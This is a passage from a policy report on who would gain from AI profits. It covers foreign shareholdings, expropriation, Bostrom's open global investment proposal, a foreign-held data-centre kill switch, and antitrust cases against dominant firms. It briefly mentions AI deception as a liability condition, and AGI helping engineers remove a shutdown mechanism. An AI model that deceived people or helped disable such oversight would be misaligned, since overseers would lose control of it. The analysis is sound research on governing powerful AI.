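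Diversified investors might still gain from a monopoly, whichever company had it, because a monopolist can charge more than competing companies can. But they also own many of the companies that would have to pay these higher prices. Suppose AI could produce $100 of benefits and costs almost nothing to supply. With perfect competition, customers get all $100. In the simple monopoly case described earlier, the monopolist gets $50, customers get $25 and $25 is lost. Let *f* be the fraction of customers' benefits that ends up as profit at companies in the investor's portfolio. Someone who owns the same percentage of the monopolist and all these companies prefers monopoly if

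$$50 + 25f > 100f$$

which means that *f* must be less than two-thirds. If AI's customers kept nearly all their savings as profit, the investor would do better with competition and cheap AI. But Nordhaus found that competition passes most of the gains from new technology on to consumers, so *f* is probably well below two-thirds. A diversified investor interested only in money would then have good reason to welcome an AI monopoly.

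A diversified investor might not be able to bring about a monopoly. If one did emerge, savers would lose as consumers some of what they gained as shareholders. If the monopolist became strong enough to ignore the courts, diversification would make matters worse, because the monopolist could ruin the other businesses in the portfolio.

### What foreigners own

Foreigners held $35.3 trillion of US securities, including shares and bonds, at the end of June 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities as of June 30, 2025* (2026). More than half of this, roughly $19.9 trillion, was in shares. That estimate adds the year's increase of about $3 trillion, which came mainly from rising prices, to the $16.9 trillion the Treasury had counted a year earlier.

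These figures show less about who would finally receive the money, because the survey often records the country of a fund or custodian rather than that of the people behind it. If an American invests in a Cayman Islands fund that buys Nvidia shares, those shares can appear as foreign-owned. If a German saver invests in a fund registered in Ireland, the survey may assign the fund's holdings to Ireland. The survey also leaves out direct investments, in which a foreigner holds at least 10 per cent of a company's votes.

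Even so, foreign savers have a large claim on the profits of US companies, including those that own stakes in AI developers. For example, if Norway's fund owns 1.3 per cent of Amazon and of Alphabet, roughly its share of other large US companies, its indirect stake in Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the offering price. Norway could therefore benefit from American AI without having a leading developer of its own or deciding specifically to invest in one.

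### Limits on votes and information

The US government objects much less to foreigners receiving profits from a sensitive company than to their controlling it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of a US business. Since a reform in 2018, it can also review smaller investments in companies that make critical technologies if the investor would get a board seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology. The president can block a deal or, if the investor never obtained approval, undo it years later.

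A foreign pension fund that buys ordinary shares on the stock market gets none of these privileges, so the committee has no reason to interfere. A sovereign fund that wants a large private stake can usually avoid interference by giving up any special rights. The rules therefore push foreign investors towards stakes that offer a financial return but no control. Foreign investors in the leading US developers would have little control anyway, but a government that invested to learn how the technology worked or to influence its use would get much less than it wanted.

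In some industries, US law caps the share of a company's votes that foreigners may hold. The cap for US airlines, for example, is 25 per cent. Congress could set a similar cap for AI companies without changing foreigners' right to profits.

Foreign investors in Chinese technology companies often have an even weaker claim. China restricts foreign ownership in parts of its internet industry, so many companies sell foreigners shares in a holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands. The holding company has a contractual right to the Chinese business's profits but does not own the business. If a Chinese company with this structure gained a decisive lead, its foreign shareholders would depend on Chinese courts to enforce contracts designed to get around China's ownership restrictions.

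### Forced sales

A government can force a foreign owner to sell a company it has already bought. In 2016 and 2018 the Chinese company Kunlun bought the American dating app Grindr for a total of about $245 million. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States later made Kunlun sell Grindr because of concerns about users' personal data. Kunlun received about $608 million for it in 2020, more than twice what it had paid.

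In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. After several delays, ByteDance transferred the US business to a joint venture in January 2026 and kept just under 20 per cent. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX took 15 per cent each. Vice President JD Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, far less than most outside estimates. An owner who has to sell by a deadline to government-approved buyers cannot expect a full price.

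The TikTok sale also shows that a company's nationality can differ from that of its shareholders. Outside investors, including American firms such as Susquehanna and General Atlantic, owned about 60 per cent of ByteDance. If ByteDance sold too cheaply, Americans bore part of the loss. One of the new owners belonged to a foreign government, although a friendlier one. The United States chose among foreign owners by how much it trusted their governments, and investors in a leading AI company could expect similar treatment.

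### Seizure in wartime

In a war, a government may take foreigners' property without paying. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, Congress created an Alien Property Custodian to seize German assets. The custodian took the American business of Bayer, the German maker of aspirin, and auctioned it in December 1918 for $5.3 million. The buyer, Sterling Products, also got the right to use Bayer's name in the United States. Bayer did not regain full use of its name there until 1994, when it bought Sterling's North American non-prescription medicine business for $1 billion.

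Owning shares through a neutral country may not protect a foreign investor from seizure. Before the Second World War, the German chemical group IG Farben held its American subsidiary, General Aniline & Film, through a Swiss company. The US government seized the subsidiary in 1942, arguing that the real owners were German. The Swiss company denied this and fought the case until the 1960s. A foreign investor in AI who used a fund in Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands could face the same argument, and courts might need decades to settle it.

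A government can also deprive owners of the use of their property without taking legal title to it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In December 2025 European Union governments decided to keep the assets in Europe frozen indefinitely, but they could not agree to use them for a loan to Ukraine and borrowed €90 billion instead. Russia could not use its money, but the law still gave it some protection, because Belgium, which held most of the assets, feared that a court might order it to repay Russia.

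Russia stopped most foreigners from selling their Russian shares. The index provider MSCI removed these shares from its indexes at a price of effectively zero, and BlackRock's clients lost about $17 billion. They still owned the shares on paper, but could not sell them or easily collect dividends. A global index fund protects savers against one company failing, but not against a government cutting foreign investors off from every company in its country at once.

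### When a host country would honour foreign claims

The strongest protection for foreign shareholders may be that other governments can retaliate. American investors held $15.3 trillion of foreign shares at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury. Suppose foreigners own a fifth of an American AI company worth $20 trillion. The United States could gain $4 trillion by cancelling their shares, but it would put several times that amount of American property at risk. It would also find it much harder to sell shares or government debt to foreigners again.

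This threat is weaker than it looks from the totals. If the United States took shares only from Chinese investors, China could retaliate only against American property within its reach, and Europe might stay out. American savers would also bear the losses from retaliation, while the US government kept the shares it had seized. Above all, a country with a decisive lead would have less to fear from retaliation, because it would no longer need foreign money and its AI could win most conflicts.

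Cross-border shareholdings would therefore do most to spread the gains from AI if the leading company were very profitable but its country still depended on others. Savers in Oslo or Singapore would then receive part of the profits through their funds. Their holdings would carry too few votes and too little inside information to let them capture the lead. If the lead became decisive, the host government could cancel foreigners' shares just when they were worth most.

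## Bostrom's proposal to spread ownership across the world

In a working paper published in July 2025 and revised the following month, Bostrom proposes a model he calls *open global investment*. Companies would build AGI, investors anywhere could buy their shares, and the host country's government would set the safety rules. The model incorporates the idea that a government would be less tempted to seize a leading AI company if the country's richest citizens owned shares in it and other countries could respond by switching off its data centres.

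Bostrom described his proposal as "basically the status quo", with wider ownership and better protection for owners. He was not strongly convinced that it was right, but wanted people to be able to compare it with plans for a state project or a new international body. He meant it mainly for the years before superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Anthropic was still private when he wrote. Its listing in November 2026 brought the industry closer to his model by spreading profits more widely, but it barely spread voting power.

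### One company or several

Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company, AGI Corp. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, may buy its shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The company can issue shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Everyone might be able to buy the one-vote shares, while shares with more votes might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The US government can still vet the company's staff, ban a product or stop work on stronger models.

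Governments could put AGI Corp far ahead by subsidising it, cutting its taxes and keeping advanced chips from its competitors. The company could then buy those competitors, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. The version with several companies needs none of this help, so it is much closer to how the industry works now.

Bostrom did not choose between the version with a single company and the version with several. Several companies would probably make faster progress and charge less, but if one refused to sell a harmful product, another might sell it instead. A single company could stop for months to test its AI without a competitor overtaking it.

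The one-company version carries the greater risk of private capture. The government would hold back the company's rivals, exempt it from antitrust law and promise never to nationalise it, protections the company would otherwise have to secure by itself. The outcome would then depend mostly on who held the votes. If 1 per cent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one each, the holders of that 1 per cent would outvote everyone else by about ten to one.

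### Why owners might keep the peace

Under Bostrom's model, politicians and business leaders who own shares in AGI Corp would have a reason to defend its property rights, because they would lose money if a government seized it. He compared this with multinational companies that invite prominent local families to invest alongside them when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts. American defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in important political districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs, so it would need another source of political support.

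Rich Americans would protect foreign shareholders only if a seizure hurt them too. If foreigners owned a fifth of the company and the government cancelled only their shares, every remaining share would be worth a quarter more, so American shareholders would have a reason to support the seizure. A full nationalisation would hurt American shareholders as well, but the politicians who could order it might care more about commanding AGI than about their investments. A politician with $5 million in AGI Corp might gladly give up that money to control AGI.

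Shares could also give a rival government less reason to race. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of winning a race for AGI and cares only about its share of the gains. If it owns none of the American company, it gets nothing by not racing, so it races even if the danger is very high. If it owns 20 per cent, it gets 20 per cent of the gains by not racing. If it races and keeps its shares, it gets everything when it wins and 20 per cent when it loses, or 44 per cent on average. Racing is then worse only if it adds more than about a 55 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. The threshold falls to about 29 per cent for a government with a 10 per cent chance of winning, so shares do more to restrain rivals that are less likely to win.

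The United States could make racing less attractive by cancelling the shares of any country that raced. In the first case, this would lower the threshold from 55 to 33 per cent. But cancelling shares would be the kind of seizure the model is supposed to rule out.

Bostrom admitted that shares would "certainly" not be enough at present to persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects. He thought this might change if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous. One reader doubted that Chinese companies would ever share voting rights with American ones, and expected separate projects that agreed on a few safety standards. Bostrom answered that his model also has a version with several companies. That version is more realistic, but it would leave most of the race in place.

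### Making a seizure harder

Bostrom also listed ways to make expropriation (taking owners' property or its value) harder and more expensive. Leaders could promise not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits, and could write these promises into laws and treaties. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign companies and build data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word.

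Bostrom proposes a mechanism that would let foreign countries halt data centres inside the United States. Each country would have a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages at regular intervals, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by withholding their messages, but five could not, because four messages would still arrive.

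A shutdown switch held by foreigners would give them real power only if American engineers could not remove it, and AGI might make those engineers much better at removing it. The US government would also have to let foreigners shut down a technology that its own armed forces might depend on. Data centres abroad are easier to arrange, but each gives spies another place to steal the model. All of these protections would also help AGI Corp resist a government that wanted to regulate it for good reasons.

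Bostrom expected ordinary property law to be more reliable than international agreements. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to share atomic research both during and after the war, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946 and Britain had to develop its own bomb. In American law, a new statute can override an older treaty, but the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, even from foreigners.

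The amendment protects investors less well than this suggests. Courts normally base compensation on the market value on the day of the taking. If the government took a company worth $1.3 trillion just before its AI made it worth $20 trillion, it could pay full market value and shareholders would still lose nearly all the gains. Investors may also recover nothing even when a court finds that the government acted unlawfully, as one of Bostrom's own examples shows. In 1933 Congress cancelled promises to pay debts in gold. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court found that Congress had no power to break this promise in the government's own bonds, but decided by five votes to four that the bondholder could recover nothing.

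Another reader objected that President Trump had made it impossible for the United States to guarantee anything to foreign governments. Bostrom replied that foreigners still wanted American assets, and that yields on 30-year government bonds were not especially high by historical standards. But as someone pointed out in the same discussion, people may buy American assets because they expect the country to recover first from a crash. These yields are also evidence only of normal conditions, not of how the government would treat a company with a decisive lead.

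Investors would have even less protection if the leading company were Chinese. Bostrom replied that this made his model less likely in China, not less desirable. That is consistent, but it weakens his case because he recommended the model largely for being practical. Algon (2025) estimated in *Open Global Investment*, a summary of the debate, that the model would take months to set up, compared with years for a state or international project. Months seem plausible for selling shares, but not for negotiating treaties or persuading Washington to accept foreign control over its data centres.

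### Whether shares would be fairer than a national project

Bostrom argued that open investment would be more equal than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity from ownership. He compared the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything.

To calculate it, line people up from poorest to richest and plot what share of the total the poorest 10 per cent own, then the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. If the area under this curve is $B$, the coefficient is $1 - 2B$. When a fraction $p$ of humanity owns everything in equal parts, the curve stays at zero until it reaches those people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area is a triangle with base $p$ and height 1, so

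$$G = 1 - 2 \times \frac{p}{2} = 1 - p$$

Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would have a global Gini coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom put the figure for world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is what it would be if 8 to 10 per cent of humanity owned all the shares equally.

His range is a guess. He started with the coefficient for all wealth, 0.89, and raised it slightly because shares are more concentrated. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of listed shares but only about 35 per cent of wealth. The true figure may be higher, because many people own no shares at all. If a fraction $q$ of humanity owns shares, and the coefficient among those owners is $G_o$, the coefficient for everyone is

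$$G = 1 - q(1 - G_o)$$

If a fifth of humanity owned shares and the Gini coefficient among those owners was 0.8, the coefficient for all of humanity would be 0.96, the same as for the national project. For that figure to be 0.91, the coefficient among owners would have to be only 0.55.

The comparison also assumes that Americans would keep all the gains. If they shared 5 per cent equally among all of humanity, the national project's score would fall to 0.91. Bostrom pointed out that taxes would also spread the gains from AGI Corp, but he acknowledged that most of a company's tax normally goes to the country where it is incorporated.

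Bostrom applied the same coefficients to influence, which is harder to justify. Even if the 39 per cent of Anthropic's votes that its founders do not hold were as widely spread as Bostrom's estimate for shares, the coefficient for votes would be $1 - 0.39 \times 0.09 \approx 0.965$, slightly worse than the national project's. But the national project's coefficient assumes that every American has equal influence, which is just as unrealistic. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. If a few people were in charge in both cases, both coefficients would be almost 1 and the comparison would be useless.

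Bostrom's geographic argument is stronger, because shares would bring some of the money to savers in many countries that a national project would leave out. People with no savings would still get very little. Bostrom replied that they would probably do no better under any realistic alternative, and suggested that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. But a 1 per cent stake in a company worth $1.3 trillion costs $13 billion, about as much as Malawi's economy produces in a year, so someone richer would have to pay for it.

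Governments could instead build AGI together, an option that Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers. One precedent is Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network and allocated votes largely by each country's investment and use. Bostrom thought that such a body might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and that its members could avoid US tax on their profits. But governments would need years to negotiate it and a great deal of public money to fund it. Intelsat also did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building a competing system.

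### Profit and catastrophic risk

Some readers doubted that investors should own a technology that could kill everyone. One argued that a company's duty to its shareholders would push it to choose speed over safety. But American boards have wide discretion to give up profit, and Bostrom expected shareholders to care about AGI's effect on their own lives as well as on their dividends.

Competition is a more serious problem. A company that stops alone gives up its profits and still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race to AGI mathematically. In the model, companies race once the market passes a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Consolidation improves the outcome in some of the settings considered, which partly supports having only one company.

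Bostrom noted that his model has two vetoes, because either the company or the government can stop a dangerous AI. In a state project, only the government can. The second veto helps most if the company and the government judge independently. If each would miss one danger in five, they would then both miss only one in 25. But the model encourages powerful people to own shares, and officials who did would lose money by delaying a product. If this gave officials the same reasons as the company to approve it, the government and the company might miss nearly the same dangers, and the share missed by both would be closer to one in five.

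A commenter similarly said that people who invest in AI companies have a lot to lose by criticising the company or supporting regulation that would lower its value. Regulators would also have to work quickly. Bostrom thought that if AI improved greatly within months, the government might need its own representatives inside the company or a permanent oversight board. He accepted that this could turn into a public-private partnership, which might require extra protection for shareholders.

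According to Algon, Wei Dai objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for making human extinction more likely. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Bostrom thought it would be wrong to confiscate the wealth of people who had followed the existing rules, but he was willing to consider higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on gains above $1 trillion. A founder who gained $3 trillion would then pay another $200 billion and keep most of the rest.

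Another reader preferred to make companies pay for the harm they caused, using a formula by the economist Robin Hanson:

$$D = (M + H) \times F^N$$

Here $D$ is the damages a company owes and $H$ is the harm to its victims. Lawmakers choose $M$, a fixed addition, and $F$, a multiplier greater than 1. $N$ counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm, including deception by the AI and negligent monitoring by its owner. If an AI did $10 billion of harm, four conditions contributed, and lawmakers had set $M$ at $1 billion and $F$ at 3, the company would owe $11 billion × 81 = $891 billion. This would give shareholders a strong reason to avoid small disasters, although nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

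The objection most relevant to private capture is that an arrangement meant to be temporary might become permanent. If AGI Corp became the most valuable company in history, its owners could block any later attempt to change who controlled it. Bostrom hoped that by then superintelligent advisers would help leaders design something better. But the leaders would still need the power to impose it on the company, and they might already have promised away some of that power to reassure investors.

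### Whether a tiny stake would be enough

Ownership might matter much less if AGI made people astronomically rich. Bostrom observed that someone with ten solar systems could satisfy almost any personal need as well as someone with 1,000 galaxies. People with no shares might do just as well, because if one owner of 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1 per cent, everyone now alive would share a galaxy. If it had 100 billion stars, each of 8 billion people would get about a dozen stars. Charities that own part of an AI company could make similar gifts, as could governments that taxed the winners.

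By this reasoning, even today's smallest investors would do well. The saver in the earlier example, with $440 indirectly invested in Anthropic, owns about one part in 2.5 billion of the company. If Anthropic came to own a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and nobody diluted or cancelled the stake, the saver would own about 40 stars.

If so, there would be little reason to spread ownership more widely, but Bostrom had several doubts. The gains may not be astronomical, for example if the universe is a simulation or if others have a claim to the galaxies. Generous people may become less generous once they own so much. Some people care about having more than others, so they would not be satisfied with ten solar systems if someone else had 1,000 galaxies. A government deciding whether to race would not be much reassured by the chance that a future trillionaire will be kind. It might be more reassured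 by owning shares whose price it could watch rising, especially if they came with votes.

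## Whether antitrust law could break a private lead

Under Bostrom's plan for a single AGI company, the US government would promise not to enforce antitrust law against the company. Without that promise, the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, the states and private plaintiffs could sue it. Antitrust suits have twice broken up American companies that dominated a vital industry, but both cases took years, and the shareholders kept their money.

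### What a monopolist may do

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 forbids monopolising a market. The Clayton Act of 1914 also bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

Having a monopoly is not illegal in itself. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a company breaks section 2 of the Sherman Act only if it has monopoly power in a particular market and gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. That something else is usually *exclusionary conduct*, which keeps rivals out without giving customers anything better. For example, a dominant company may be breaking the law if it pays phone makers to refuse a competitor's software, but not if customers prefer its own. It may also charge those customers as much as they will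 pay. Google relies on this rule in a current appeal, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

An AI company could get very far ahead without breaking American antitrust law. It can legally automate its research and keep its best model to itself, since even a monopolist has no general duty to help its competitors. It can also buy large numbers of chips if it has a use for them. It would run a greater legal risk if it made suppliers promise not to serve anyone else, bought its closest rivals or sabotaged their systems. A software intelligence explosion is probably a company's best route to a decisive lead, and it is among the routes that antitrust law does least to block.

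A plaintiff also has to say which market the company has monopolised. American courts usually look for a share of around 70 per cent or more. A company that sold an old model and used a much better one internally might have only 30 per cent of the market for AI services, so it would not count as a monopolist even while its lead over other companies was growing.

European Union law is stricter with dominant companies. They may still win customers with a better product, but courts give them a special responsibility not to weaken competition further, and they can break the law just by charging unfairly high prices. Courts presume that a company with half the market is dominant. The Digital Markets Act also imposes duties on certain large platforms without anyone having to prove abuse. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Act over how Facebook and Instagram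 obtained users' consent to combine their personal data, according to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for abusing a dominant position. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $6.8 billion. A fine of that size would do little to deter a company that expected its lead to be worth trillions, though it would hurt one with thin profits.

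### Five monopoly cases

| Case | Finding | Remedy | Time from suit to result | Effect on owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Illegal monopoly (1911) | Split into 34 companies | 4½ years | Received shares in the successor companies |
| AT&T | None, because it settled (1982) | Gave up its local telephone business, which became seven companies (1984) | 9 years | Kept their AT&T shares and received shares in all seven |
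| Microsoft | Illegally protected its Windows monopoly (2000, largely upheld 2001) | Rules on its conduct (2002), after an appeals court cancelled a break-up | 4½ years | Kept the whole company |
| Google search | Illegal monopoly (2024) | Limits on contracts and an order to share data (2025) | Over 5 years until the remedy took effect, with appeals pending | Kept the whole company |
| Meta | No monopoly (2025) | None | 5 years, with an appeal pending | Kept the whole company |

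John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of American oil at its height. It had obtained secret discounts from railways, bought out competitors and cut prices where others tried to compete. The government sued in 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the company in 1911. By then its share of refining had already fallen to about two-thirds, because new companies had grown up to sell oil found in Texas and elsewhere.

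AT&T owned most of America's local telephone lines and the main long-distance network. The Justice Department sued in 1974, accusing the company of using the local lines to shut out competitors in equipment and long-distance calls. AT&T settled during the trial and gave up the local lines, so it no longer controlled connections its competitors needed.

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 per cent of personal computers when the Justice Department and 20 states sued the company in 1998. Microsoft feared that programmers would write software for Netscape's web browser that worked on any computer, making Windows less important. It used its contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape off people's machines. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. An appeals court agreed that Microsoft had protected its monopoly illegally, but cancelled the break-up,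 partly because the judge had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had talked to journalists about the case. The government then accepted rules that required Microsoft to share technical information and stop punishing computer makers who favoured its rivals, but by then Netscape had lost nearly all its users.

The Microsoft ruling would still help a young AI company in Netscape's position. It was enough for the appeals court that Microsoft had suppressed a product that could reasonably have become a serious competitor to Windows. The government did not have to prove that Netscape would have become one.

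The Google case began in 2020. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally kept its monopoly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. He limited such contracts to one year and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. But he let the payments continue, even though he accepted that nobody else could outbid Google (Sharma 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). Shortly after the final judgment of December 2025, Apple signed a multibillion-dollar deal to build Google's Gemini into Siri.

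Mehta also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system. His order took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google did not yet have to share any data because a technical committee had not settled the terms, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling, or at least to stop AI companies such as OpenAI from receiving the data. The states want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default. They argued that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", in a brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google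 Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

A second judge declined to break up Google. In September 2026 Leonie Brinkema rejected the government's request to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although she had found that it monopolised parts of online advertising. She ordered Google to work better with competing systems, under six years of supervision, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

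The FTC did even worse against Meta. It sued in 2020 to reverse the purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which it had allowed at the time. In November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly, because so many people now used TikTok and YouTube instead. The FTC argued on appeal that he should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the case began rather than at trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The appeal was still pending in October 2026.

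### How owners survive a break-up

Standard Oil's owners grew richer after the court broke up the company. The court ordered the parent company to give its shares in the subsidiaries to its own shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the parent, so he received about a quarter of its stake in each subsidiary. The shares of several successors rose sharply in the following year, and by common estimates his fortune grew from about $300 million to $900 million by 1913. Much of this growth was due to the spread of cars, which needed petrol, but the break-up did not stop him from benefiting. AT&T's investors also kept their stakes after its break-up, receiving one share in each of the seven new companies for every ten AT&T shares they held.

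A break-up can therefore end a company's dominance but still leave its owners as rich as before. It might not create much competition at first. Standard Oil's successors had the same main shareholders, an early case of common ownership, and for years most of them kept to their old territories.

The people in charge could lose more, depending on what happens to their votes. Suppose a court splits an AI company like Anthropic into three, and each successor has the same share classes as the original. The founders would still have just over half of the general votes in all three. To make the companies independent, the court would have to bar the founders from controlling more than one, or make them give up their special shares. Courts have this sort of power. In 1961 the Supreme Court made the chemical company DuPont give up its 23 per cent stake in General Motors.

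Breaking up an AI company would also differ from breaking up an oil company, because a court could give each successor a copy of the same AI model, whereas only one successor can have a given refinery. In the earlier example, company A's software had become 16 times as efficient as company B's. If they had equal numbers of chips and a court split A in half, each half would still have eight times B's effective computing power. The break-up would turn a monopoly into a duopoly, with both companies far ahead of everyone else.

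An order to share the technology would do more for B. An earlier antitrust case against AT&T ended in 1956 with the company required to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents, mostly free of charge. A court could similarly make a leading AI company license its model to competitors. Its shareholders would lose much more than in a break-up, because the company could no longer charge monopoly prices. But if the model was dangerous, licensing would give more companies access to it.

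### Partnerships and hiring deals

In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three investors had put in more than $20 billion in total, in return for shares of profits or revenue, some rights to be consulted, and promises that the developers would spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, but they worried that the developers would find it hard to change suppliers, that other start-ups would have trouble getting computing power, and that the investors would see confidential information about products that competed with their own.

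British and European regulators also left these partnerships in place. According to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had warned of an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. But the authority took 15 months to decide that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Large investors in the leading developers have accepted little or no voting power, which protects the founders and also helps the investors avoid merger law.

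A company can avoid merger review by hiring a competitor's staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the competitor. Companies have to notify the US government before large purchases of shares or assets, but usually not before hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the team at the AI developer Inflection and paid to license its models. In December 2025 Nvidia made a $20 billion deal to license the chip designer Groq's technology and hire several of its key employees, including the chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*.

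The usual measure of market concentration shows what a hiring deal can hide. Regulators square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. With shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent, the index is

$$40^2 + 25^2 + 15^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 = 2{,}650$$

If the largest company buys one of the smallest, the index rises by 2 × 40 × 10 = 800. Under the 2023 US guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the index by more than 100, to a level above 1,800, and this one far exceeds both thresholds. If the leader hires the small company's researchers instead, the index stays at 2,650 on the day of the deal, because the small company still has its customers even though it has nobody to build its next model.

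Regulators can still investigate these deals afterwards. The UK competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but allowed it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, the Justice Department has examined the Groq deal and whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Favoring those customers would be much closer to illegal exclusion than simply making the best chips.

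The largest antitrust test so far may be Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models. The Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of one of the main channels for distributing AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Open models help weaker developers keep up with the leaders, so it matters who runs the site that distributes them. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips. It expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027, which gives the government time to sue first.

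The case may also test whether officials can act independently of the White House. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), President Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, and in November 2026 he lobbied its board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. NDTV reported no sign that Trump was involved in the inquiry. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress that month, have promised their own investigation of Nvidia.

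### Courts that take years and leads that last weeks

The median time in the table is 59 months, for the Meta case. In the 28 months to June 2026, 17 different models took first place in Epoch AI's rankings. At that rate, about 36 models would take the lead during a 59-month case. The length of tasks AI can handle has also been doubling every few months. In 2001, the appeals court in the Microsoft case remarked that six years seemed like an eternity in the computer industry.

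Slow courts do little harm if the lead is temporary, because competitors will probably catch up before the judge rules. Standard Oil and Meta both faced much stronger competition by the end of their cases than at the start. Delay is most dangerous if the lead is growing. The hypothetical company in Davidson's scenario has nine months to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world. If the government sued on the first day, the company would have finished before a typical case reached trial.

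The trial judge's approach in the Meta case would make delay a bigger problem. If a company must still have a monopoly at the time of the trial for a case against it to succeed, it benefits from delay whenever competition is increasing. A company with a decisive lead would still be dominant by then, so delay wouldn't help it in this way, but it might have become too powerful for a court to do much about it.

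Regulators can act faster against mergers. The parties to a large merger normally have to wait at least 30 days after notifying the government, which can demand more information or ask a court to block the deal. A leading company that tried to buy its nearest competitor would probably face a challenge before it got the competitor's chips and staff. But a company doesn't need antitrust approval to grow through its own research.

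Some regulators can issue temporary orders in monopoly cases. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend rules that would have kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about five months after it began investigating. Such an order might save a competitor that needs access to a platform. It would be less useful against a company that was ahead because its AI did better research, since the regulator would have no specific rule to suspend.

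A long antitrust case can also restrain a company before it ends. Bill Gates later said that the suit against Microsoft had distracted the company and contributed to its losing the phone software market to Android. He had an obvious interest in blaming the suit rather than Microsoft's own mistakes, but executives who expect a trial have reason to avoid aggressive deals and incriminating emails. A leading AI company might treat its competitors more carefully for the same reason. But it would be less easily distracted if AI did most of its research and legal work.

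### Agreements to slow down

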